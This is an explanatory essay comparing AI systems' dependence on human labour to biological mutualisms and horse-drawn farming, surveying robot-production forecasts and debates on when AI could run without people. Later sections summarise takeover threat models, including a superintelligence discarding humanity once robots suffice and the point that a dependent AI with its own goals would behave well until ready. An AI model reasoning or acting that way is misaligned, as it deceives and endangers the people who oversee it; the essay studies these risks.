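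In a 2020 field experiment, Ramírez-Flores and colleagues compared maize that could host AM fungi with related plants that had a mutation blocking the partnership. They estimated that the fungi accounted for about a third of the grain in a moderately fertilised field. Fertiliser has replaced part of the fungi's service, but most crops still host the fungi and provide them with carbon.

### Horses, tractors and lorries

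Horses and mules provided people with power and transport, pulling ploughs, wagons, trams and fire engines. In return, people fed, sheltered and bred them. Domestication makes this partnership unlike most mutualisms, because people controlled nearly every part of the animals' lives. Still, the partnership greatly increased the animals' numbers.

New machines did not reduce the number of horses at first. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Railways replaced stagecoaches on long journeys, but they also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them from there. Petrol engines were a closer substitute because they could also do short journeys and farm work.

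The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked in 1918 and had fallen by 88% by 1960, when the US Department of Agriculture ended its annual counts.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Tractors on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| 1930 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The counts exclude animals in towns, where there were roughly two million in 1920. Lorries, cars and electric trams replaced most of them sooner than tractors replaced farm horses. New York's last horse-drawn tram ran in 1917, and its fire department retired its last horses in 1922.

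On farms, tractors became a substitute for horses and mules in stages. Early tractors could plough and drive threshing machines, but most were too heavy and clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so farmers who bought one often kept some horses for that work. Lighter tractors designed for row crops went on sale in the 1920s, and rubber tyres made tractors faster and more useful in the 1930s. The number of horses and mules fell by 24% in the 1930s, 46% in the 1940s and 60% in the 1950s.

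A horse has to eat even on days when it doesn't work. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode estimated that feeding horses and mules took around a quarter of US cropland in the 1910s. As tractors took over more jobs, a horse did less work for the same feed. A farmer could therefore be better off giving up horses before tractors could do all their work, just as an organism may be better off leaving a partner whose service still has some value.

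Most farms replaced their draft animals over about four decades, but a few uses of horses and mules lasted much longer. The US Army disbanded its last mule units in 1956, and many Amish farmers still plough with horses for religious reasons.

### The comparison with human labour

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in a 1983 essay on technology and employment. He expected human labour to become less important in production, as horses had after the tractor arrived. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that workers displaced by a machine will always find other work. Horses found other work while railways were spreading, but not once engines could do nearly all their jobs more cheaply.

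Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study technology and the economy, accepted only part of this comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). They agreed that machines might eventually do much of the work people do now, and that no economic law guarantees enough well-paid jobs. But they expected demand for some human work to remain because people value contact with other people, for example in sport, theatre and care.

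They also pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. People could therefore receive an income from machines, or support laws that share the gains, even if wages fell below the cost of living. These differences might not protect people's jobs, but they are reasons why losing those jobs need not affect people as it affected horses.

### What decides the fate of the partner left behind

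A partner is more likely to survive if it can get what it needs elsewhere. Honeyguides can eat insects. Rhizobia can live in the soil or in wild legumes if farmers stop growing legumes in a field. AM fungi get carbon only from plants, but many crops and weeds still host them. By contrast, of two *E. coli* strains that had fed each other amino acids, one became independent under stress and the other died out.

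Working horses declined because people owned most of them and decided which would breed. When demand for their work fell, owners bred fewer replacements and sent many unwanted animals to slaughter. Access to food does not explain the decline, since horses can live on grass without human help, as tens of thousands of feral horses do in the western United States. Mules are almost always sterile, so new ones are born only if people keep crossing horses with donkeys. Honeyguides are much less exposed to such decisions, since a beekeeper who ignores them does not control whether they reproduce.

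Human control over breeding also allowed horse numbers to recover when people wanted the animals for something else. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had 7.2 million horses in 2017. Most were for recreation, shows or racing, and only about half a million were working animals. This estimate includes horses that the old farm counts left out, so the two are not directly comparable.

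The new demand for riding horses could keep horses numerous without preserving the heavy breeds that had pulled ploughs and wagons. In 1954, US breeders registered only 85 Percherons, once the country's most popular draught horse.

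## What AI systems need from people and what robots can supply

Writers have compared people who make machines to pollinators for more than 150 years. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that machines can reproduce even though people have to make them. He says that only the humble bee (an old name for the bumblebee) can pollinate red clover, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system.

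The scholar also expects machines to stop needing some of this help. When one train whistles at another, the second gives way only because its driver hears the warning. He imagines a day when "those ears will be no longer needed" because the machine can hear for itself. Such a machine would still depend on people for other services.

In *Understanding Media* (1964), the media theorist Marshall McLuhan described people as "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world", and wrote that machines repay them with wealth. Later in the book, he repeats the comparison and adds that people have always had this role. He does not discuss in either passage whether something other than people could fill it.

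The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can manage without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together as closely during "a fairly long interim", but conceded that machines alone might do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He therefore allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

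During the interim, people would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that no program covered. A computer that could perform all these mental services would still need somebody to keep its electricity on.

### The services people supply now

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described the work AI systems would have to take over if they had no people to rely on. They would have to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, their chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. The table also lists the services people supply by paying for AI systems, permitting them and deciding what they should become.

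| Service | People who supply it now | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and cooling | Power-station operators, line crews, data-centre technicians | Automatic controls, with robots for maintenance |
| Chips, and the materials and machines for making them | Quartz miners, wafer makers, builders of lithography machines, chip-plant engineers | Robots and AI systems that have learned the engineers' work |
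| Building and repair | Construction workers, electricians, mechanics | Self-driving excavators and cranes, mobile robots with arms |
| Mining and transport | Miners, drivers, ships' crews, dock workers | Driverless vehicles and automated mining machines |
| Money, ownership and legal permission | Customers, investors, company directors, governments | Businesses run by AI systems, if the law allows them |
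| Research direction, data and evaluation | AI researchers, people who write or label training data, testers | AI systems |

Automatic controls already handle much of the moment-to-moment running of power stations and cooling systems, but people build, inspect and repair the equipment. Cotra points out that AI systems could be capable of this work without companies having deployed them widely enough to do it. If people disappeared while power stations still depended on them for maintenance, AI systems might be unable to build and deploy robots fast enough to keep the grid running.

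Chip making may be the hardest service to replace, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced workers. Cotra and Lee disagree about how much this matters in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the world's chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

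Cotra gives two reasons why AI systems might not face this problem. Companies could train them on the workers' knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. AI systems might also learn well enough to rediscover what they lacked by reading textbooks and experimenting. The demand for chips does give companies a strong incentive to automate, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is already struggling to supply AI companies. But Lee suspects that chip plants have automated most of their routine work and need people mainly when a machine goes wrong. He adds that he does not know the industry well, and Cotra wants someone to find out how much of TSMC's physical work machines now do.

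Lee thinks Waymo's self-driving taxis work but will still take years to spread. He argues that mining needs people in particular places. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the remaining 1%. The same is true of climbing telephone poles or connecting cables in crawl spaces.

Money and legal permission differ from the other services because AI systems need them only while people control the economy. An AI system is not a legal person, so a company with human owners has to own its chips and land, sign its contracts and pay its bills. If no people were left, this need would disappear, much as the fenced acacias no longer needed defence against large mammals. AI systems are also still poor at running businesses. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares watching the AI model Claude run a small shop to watching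 a child run a lemonade stand.

AI systems have gone furthest in replacing people in research, according to the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

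### Robots in 2026

Robots already do a great deal of factory work, but their numbers are growing much more slowly than the abilities of AI software. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots, mostly programmable arms, in 2024 (*Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, 2025) and more than 600,000 in 2025 (*117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). At that 11% growth rate, annual installations would double in six to seven years.

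The number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. This was an increase of about 400,000, so roughly 200,000 of the year's 600,000 or so new robots must have replaced old ones. An AI population that relied on robots would have to replace those that went out of service as well as add more.

The robots are also unevenly spread. Asia received 74% of those installed in 2024. China's factories have around 2 million in use, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The United States installed only 38,000 in 2025, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and more than a third went to the car industry.

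Humanoid robots are much rarer than industrial arms. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how quickly production was doubling, based on the trend since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
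| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

The doubling time for humanoids is a weak guide to the future. Production is easier to double when it starts from a few hundred robots, and most of today's humanoids can do little useful work. Customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because businesses use them for inspection, security and surveillance.

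People disagree about whether robots are held back by their bodies or their software. Binder argues that the hardware has been good enough for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, AI software with comparable skill could do it too. He adds that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

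Lee thinks hands remain a serious obstacle. Robots can dance, but they still struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, because they need to judge exactly how much force to apply. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals after a cut. He also doubts robots can match the body's endurance. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades.

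Successful remote operation is good evidence that a machine can perform a task, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply for years. Binder's examples come from work where a person could not be present, which justified an expensive machine and a skilled maintenance crew. Lee's objection about repair therefore still applies even if Binder is right about hands.

Robot software has improved. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Cotra mentions a recent advance by Google DeepMind, which released videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. These are the company's own demonstrations, and videos of successes do not show how often the robots fail.

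The failure rate is especially important in long tasks. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds on 37% of attempts. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds on 99%. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take.

### Tasks, jobs and self-sufficiency

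A machine automates a task when it does one piece of work, such as welding a joint. It automates a job when it does everything an employer hires a person for, including the awkward cases. AI is self-sufficient only if AI systems and machines can keep running and replace themselves without human work. This requires automating every job they depend on, including the jobs involved in making and repairing the robots.

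Cotra defines the milestone with a thought experiment that resembles a removal experiment in biology. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Her definition also requires the population to grow, so the AI systems would eventually have to find new materials and sources of power, and might have to protect themselves from hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

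A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path towards this milestone into stages according to what would happen to a sector's output if people stopped working in it. This is roughly how biologists measure dependence, with output in place of fitness.

| Stage | What happens if people stop working | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | Output stops | 100% |
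| Adequacy | Output falls steeply, but machines still produce something | Just below 100% |
| Parity | Output falls, but by less than it would without the AI systems | Lower, with no fixed value |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Below 0% |

Cotra argues that every major sector is still at the first stage. Removing farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing the people would cut them by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. A machine can therefore be extremely useful without making its users any less necessary.

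AI has reached supremacy in chess, since a person can only slow a strong program down or make it play worse, much as the fungus made the spring wheat grow less. In AI research, it may be close to adequacy. Cotra thinks AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they had to replace all human researchers today, although she would not be very surprised if they could make slow progress.

Even if robots could do the necessary work in every sector, AI systems would be self-sufficient only if the robots could also repair or replace equipment at least as fast as it wore out. If robots repaired power stations half as fast as the stations broke down, the electricity supply would shrink until it failed.

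### Why the last tasks matter so much

The tasks that machines cannot do may have little effect on how fast an economy grows, yet still prevent it from running without people. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Suppose 1,000 people divide their time equally among 20 tasks, so that each task takes the work of 50 people. If robots take over 19 of the tasks, all 1,000 people can do the last one, and output can rise 20-fold. Output would still fall to zero if the people left, because nobody would be doing the last task.

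The same reasoning applies to materials. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. But a service can be essential even if it is a small share of spending. An economy without any mining would eventually run out of metal.

Employers also have little reason to automate the final tasks. Lee expects them to use specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and repair the machine. Paying someone to do the last 1% of the work is cheaper than building a humanoid that can do everything. Companies could then expand by adding both robots and workers, and never become able to operate without the workers.

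In 1960, Licklider described a similar situation in some large computer systems, where operators mainly did the work that had proved impractical to automate. He called these systems semi-automatic, not symbiotic, because their designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover the remaining tasks. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, and then a single kind of AI model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. If physical skills develop in the same way, robots could take over thousands of minor tasks at once, even though automating each one separately would not have been worthwhile.

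### Making the robots

A self-sufficient AI population would also have to make the robots that do everything else. At present, people and human-run factories supply almost everything needed to make a robot, from the screws in its joints to the building where workers assemble it.

Denain and Rivière compared the parts that robots need with the world's output of each. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, one at each major joint, and about six of them are planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry uses any.

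This calculation assumes a robot with fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or motorised joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers adopted designs that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Better hands would make each robot more useful but harder to mass-produce.

Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, roughly 40,000 people to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Robots could eventually do this work, but people would have to build and staff the first factories.

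A proposal for industry on the Moon, summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, illustrates how a self-sufficient industry might develop. The first generation of machines would make gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Later generations would add plastics, chemicals and fabrics. Only the sixth would make all its own electronics, so the settlement would have to import at least some of them until then. AI systems on Earth would start with existing factories and chip plants, but they would face the same difficulty, because the electronics they need most are also among the hardest parts to make.

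The number of robots AI systems would need depends on how long each robot lasts. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently help to sustain the world's AI systems. Suppose robots had to replace 20 million of them, one for one. If each robot lasted five years, factories would have to make 4 million a year to keep the number steady. That would rise to 20 million a year if each lasted one year, and to about a billion a year if each lasted a week. Repairs could reduce these numbers, but they would also require robots and parts.

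Durability also affects whether anyone will buy the robots. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a person who costs $30 an hour. The robot would have to match the person's work for 1,000 hours, and the estimate leaves out electricity, software and repairs. A robot that broke down for good after a week would have done about $5,000 worth of work.

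### Forecasts of robot production

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories would still need years to build enough of them. Denain and Rivière consider a surge in demand beginning at the end of 2027, when the world might be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They assume that ordinary engineers and factory workers run the expansion without help from robots or superintelligent AI.

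Construction would take up much of the first year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

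They also looked at how industries had responded to earlier surges in demand. American output of fighter planes had been growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and grew 2.8-fold a year during it. When they applied a range of such accelerations to humanoids, they estimated output of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. The lower estimates are probably more realistic, because they allow for the time it takes to build factories and for the shortage of reducers.

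Binder estimates how fast the whole economy could grow if it made its own workers. He assumes that AI can already do all human mental work at a competitive cost and that robots can then do the physical work. Using official 2017 US data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that physical output could, at the fastest, double about every year. It would double every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and in closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

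These rates apply once the robot economy exists. Building it would be slower because today's economy has few of the necessary machines. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is faster than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids alone, but Binder counts robots of every kind, including excavators and robotic arms.

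Binder thinks his method underestimates growth because it keeps production methods that suit human workers. However, his result also depends on robots being able to replace workers in every industry that matters, which Lee disputes. The calculation shows that a shortage of workers now limits industrial growth, and that raw materials would not stop an automated economy from expanding quickly. It cannot show whether or when the automation will be complete.

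The research organisation Forethought proposed a faster version of this idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI systems first direct human labour, then machines reproduce themselves without it, and finally manufacturing works with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a case for physical output doubling every week. Such speeds would require technology far beyond anything in Binder's data, so the forecasts of a week and a year differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about inventions.

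People still do physical work in the first of these phases. Lee agrees that AI systems might be able to run a whole society through people who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He doubts that people would put up with it, though. Cotra suggests that this might need only a thousand people, with robots doing most of the work. Lee thinks it would probably need tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across so many places.

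### When AI might become self-sufficient

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible by 2031. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra assumes that AI becomes much more capable while companies automate research and production. In her newsletter, she expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main task would then be to build and deploy enough robots. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than about two years.

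Lee bases his estimate on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Once a humanoid prototype has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. He does not think such a prototype is close.

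The delivery robots show that machines can take a long time to spread, but these robots were not very profitable. Automating a chip plant might be, so companies could invest far more in it. Cotra's forecast depends on a series of steps that have not happened yet, and a delay in any of them would push the date back. Neither forecast is based on a detailed count of the work that people now do for AI systems.

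AI systems may also be able to replace what people supply without relying on robots. Cotra suggests that very intelligent AI systems could direct people to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would bypass much of today's industry. A forecast based only on robot production would leave this out. Lee accepts that something like this is possible but thinks it might take decades.

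Cotra has said she would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robots stopped improving or if machines did not take over more of making chips and electricity. She wants researchers to estimate each year how many people AI systems still need. Lee says he would expect it sooner if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor. Production is already doubling every six months, but customers buy most humanoids for research or marketing. A better test is how many do paid work and how long they last before they need repair.

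## The argument that robots would end AI's dependence on people

AI systems cannot run without human work at present. Several writers argue that this need helps to protect people, and that the protection would end once machines could do the work instead. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems need services that people supply.
2. Machines could supply all of these services at lower cost.
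3. Whoever decides the matter would adopt the machines.
4. The need for people's services is a main reason why others keep them secure and provide for them.
5. Adopting the machines would therefore remove that protection.

Few people dispute that AI systems need human work today, so the disagreement is about the other three premises. The conclusion is only that people would lose one protection, and writers who predict extinction need further premises about what happens next.

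### Who would stop needing people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems themselves would abandon the partnership with people. They expect a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every mental task, to have goals that its developers did not intend. In their account, it would need people only until it had its own machines to run its power stations and factories. It would then use the Earth's resources for its goals, and people would die as a result. This closely fits the biological definition of abandonment, because the AI would get the same services without people and persist afterwards.

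In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that requires no plan or betrayal by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, for instance, and partly because they depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they neglect people's basic needs. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Both influences would weaken as AI replaces workers, officials and soldiers.

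Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He expected that automated industries would first become able to sustain an economy without people.

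Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. AI that does people's work would remove the first motive, and AI-run surveillance and weapons could remove the second. Drago and Laine think people can still prevent this.

In both accounts, the party that leaves is a human organisation, not an AI system. A firm that replaces its staff with AI has found a substitute for their work, much as honey-hunters did when they turned to beehives. Most people could lose their jobs and influence even if the AI still depended on the firm's owners for money and legal permission.

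### Whether machines could supply everything

If AI still needed people for even one service, it would remain dependent on them, but it might need only some people. Suppose AI systems could run indefinitely with the help of 100,000 engineers. Whoever controlled the AI would have a reason to protect those engineers and the people who supply them, but not the rest of humanity. A removal experiment would show that the AI's dependence on people was 100%, even though most individuals could disappear without affecting it. Drago and Laine describe something similar in countries that rely on oil income. The state needs people to extract the oil and get it to the ports, so it invests in that work and may neglect everyone else.

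Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek writes that wages would probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then fall suddenly. In the earlier example, 1,000 people divide their time equally among 20 tasks. If robots take over 19 of the tasks and multiply fast enough to support a 20-fold rise in output, everyone can work on the last task. If the robots can support only a fivefold rise, the last task needs 250 people, and 1,000 people compete for those jobs. High wages are therefore weak evidence that people will stay necessary, since wages may be rising shortly before they collapse.

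An AI population that no longer needed people would still need robots, power stations and chip plants, just as bacteria that get an amino acid from their medium instead of a partner still need the amino acid. The AI population's dependence on this infrastructure could protect people if they controlled it. If a few owners controlled it, the dependence would protect mainly those owners, and if the machines maintained and controlled everything themselves, it would protect nobody.

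Abandoning people too early would be dangerous for the AI as well. Some plants lost their fungi with no known alternative, because natural selection does not respond to future shortages. An AI system that can plan could wait until its substitute was ready. If it had goals of its own, it would have a reason to cooperate for as long as it needed people, so good behaviour during that time would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

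### Whether people could refuse the machines

People can also plan ahead, which is the main objection to the premise that they would adopt the machines. Governments could require a person to make certain decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, or tax AI profits to pay for human work. Customers could prefer human teachers and nurses. Some communities have refused profitable machines for generations, such as the Amish farmers who still plough with horses.

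The usual reply is that a company that kept its staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. Drago and Laine imagine a company in 2030 that can buy an AI system for $10,000 a year. The system does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better, at no more than a fifth of the cost. They expect most companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, then to replace people higher up as the systems improve.

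This pressure grows with the share of human work a company keeps. Suppose wages make up 60% of a firm's costs and AI can do the same work for a fifth of the price. Replacing all the staff cuts total costs from 100 to 52, so a rival that replaces nobody has costs 92% higher. A firm that keeps 5% of its human work has costs of 54.4, less than 5% higher than the fully automated firm's. Competition could therefore eliminate most jobs while leaving room for a rule that keeps people in a few important positions. Such a rule might preserve human control, but it would not give most people an income.

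Competition between states may be harder to resist, because a state that falls behind can lose a war. Drago and Laine cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on how weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons and held power. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies, and as its use spread, power was shared more widely and inequality fell. If military strength comes to depend on AI instead of large numbers of people, power could become concentrated again and inequality could rise.

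Competition does not remove every protection. States keep some rules that raise their companies' costs, such as minimum wages and safety standards, but they adopted these rules while they needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to give temporary protection at best, and they think lasting limits would require international coordination. The more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that restrict AI may end up weaker than those that don't.

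*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two scenarios of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. It questions their assumption that AI progress would continue without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment might lead to political conflict that stops chip making or AI research before people become unnecessary. However, a disruption on that scale would also harm people, and progress could resume afterwards.

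If AI systems made the decision themselves, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, competition between companies would matter less. Refusing would protect people only as long as they could enforce their refusal. After that, the outcome would depend on the AI's goals.

### Whether being needed is what protects people

The best evidence that states neglect people they don't need comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Such a state gains little by educating its people. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine's example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals.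 The country is an imperfect test because most of that wealth is still in the ground and it has a long history of war.

A better comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, report that each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt leads some autocrats to provide welfare.

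Norway has done even better. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, but the country was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it discovered oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

These cases count against the idea that a state looks after people only if it needs their work. In Norway, citizens could vote their government out, and in Oman the ruler had to consider the risk of revolt. The cases also suggest that people are easier to protect when the institutions for doing so exist before the new source of income arrives.

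Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken these other protections too. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones might have little to fear from a revolt, and a ruler who provides welfare under threat can withdraw it later. Because oil runs out, oil states also have a reason to develop their people's skills that AI would not give them. Kulveit and colleagues add that even totalitarian states have needed security forces staffed by people who can refuse orders. Every oil state has needed human soldiers and police, so we may underestimate the danger from AI if we judge it by experience with oil.

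Most societies also provide for people who do no paid work, such as children and the retired. Affection, moral beliefs and law explain this better than usefulness does. Supporters of the argument can reply that workers pay for this care and vote for it. Nobody knows how well this care would last if the economy no longer needed anyone's work.

Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds could replace people's wages, but not the influence that their work and taxes give them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave people dependent on the state just when the state stopped needing them.

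The values of AI systems could also protect people, because a system that cared about human welfare would look after people without needing anything in return. This would answer Yudkowsky and Soares if developers could reliably produce such a system, but nobody yet knows how. It would only partly answer Kulveit and colleagues, because AI systems that faithfully served firms and governments could still leave most people without influence.

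### Whether legal rights for AI could keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a different protection. They argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do, because this would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

They start from a conflict between people and capable AI systems that have goals of their own. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs in their model, on an arbitrary scale, are:

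| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Whatever one side does, the other gets more by attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent conflict. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people could then exploit AI systems without destroying them, but would have to leave them part of the gain. This can keep the peace if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. In the second case, an AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, which would leave people with less than 2,999. People would do better to leave the AI alone and take 3,000, but the AI would then gain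 by attacking them.

Contracts work differently because both sides gain from each trade, and the gains add up over time. Suppose many years of trade would be worth an extra 3,000 to each side, a figure added here for illustration. Peace would then give each side 6,000, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack, so neither would want to attack a peaceful partner. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack as well, getting 1,000 instead of nothing.

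The proposal also depends on people having something to sell. If trade with people added less than 2,000 to the AI's payoff, a surprise attack would again be worth more than peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides must offer something valuable, but argue that people could do so for longer than many expect, because people may remain better than AI at some things and may have a comparative advantage even after AI is better at everything.

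### Trading with a better worker

Comparative advantage, which can make trade between microbes worthwhile even when one makes everything more efficiently, works the same way for people and robots. Suppose each can either make parts or do repairs:

| | Parts in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Parts given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but it makes ten fewer parts for every repair it does, while the person makes only one fewer. Both sides gain if the person does the repairs and trades each one for between one and ten parts. If each repair trades for five parts, the robot's owner gives up five parts for a repair instead of ten, and the person earns five parts an hour instead of making one.

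In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepted that AI might become better than people at every task, but used this principle to argue that people would still have work. In his example, an AI doctor could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, while a human doctor could produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would be wasteful, so the human doctor should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

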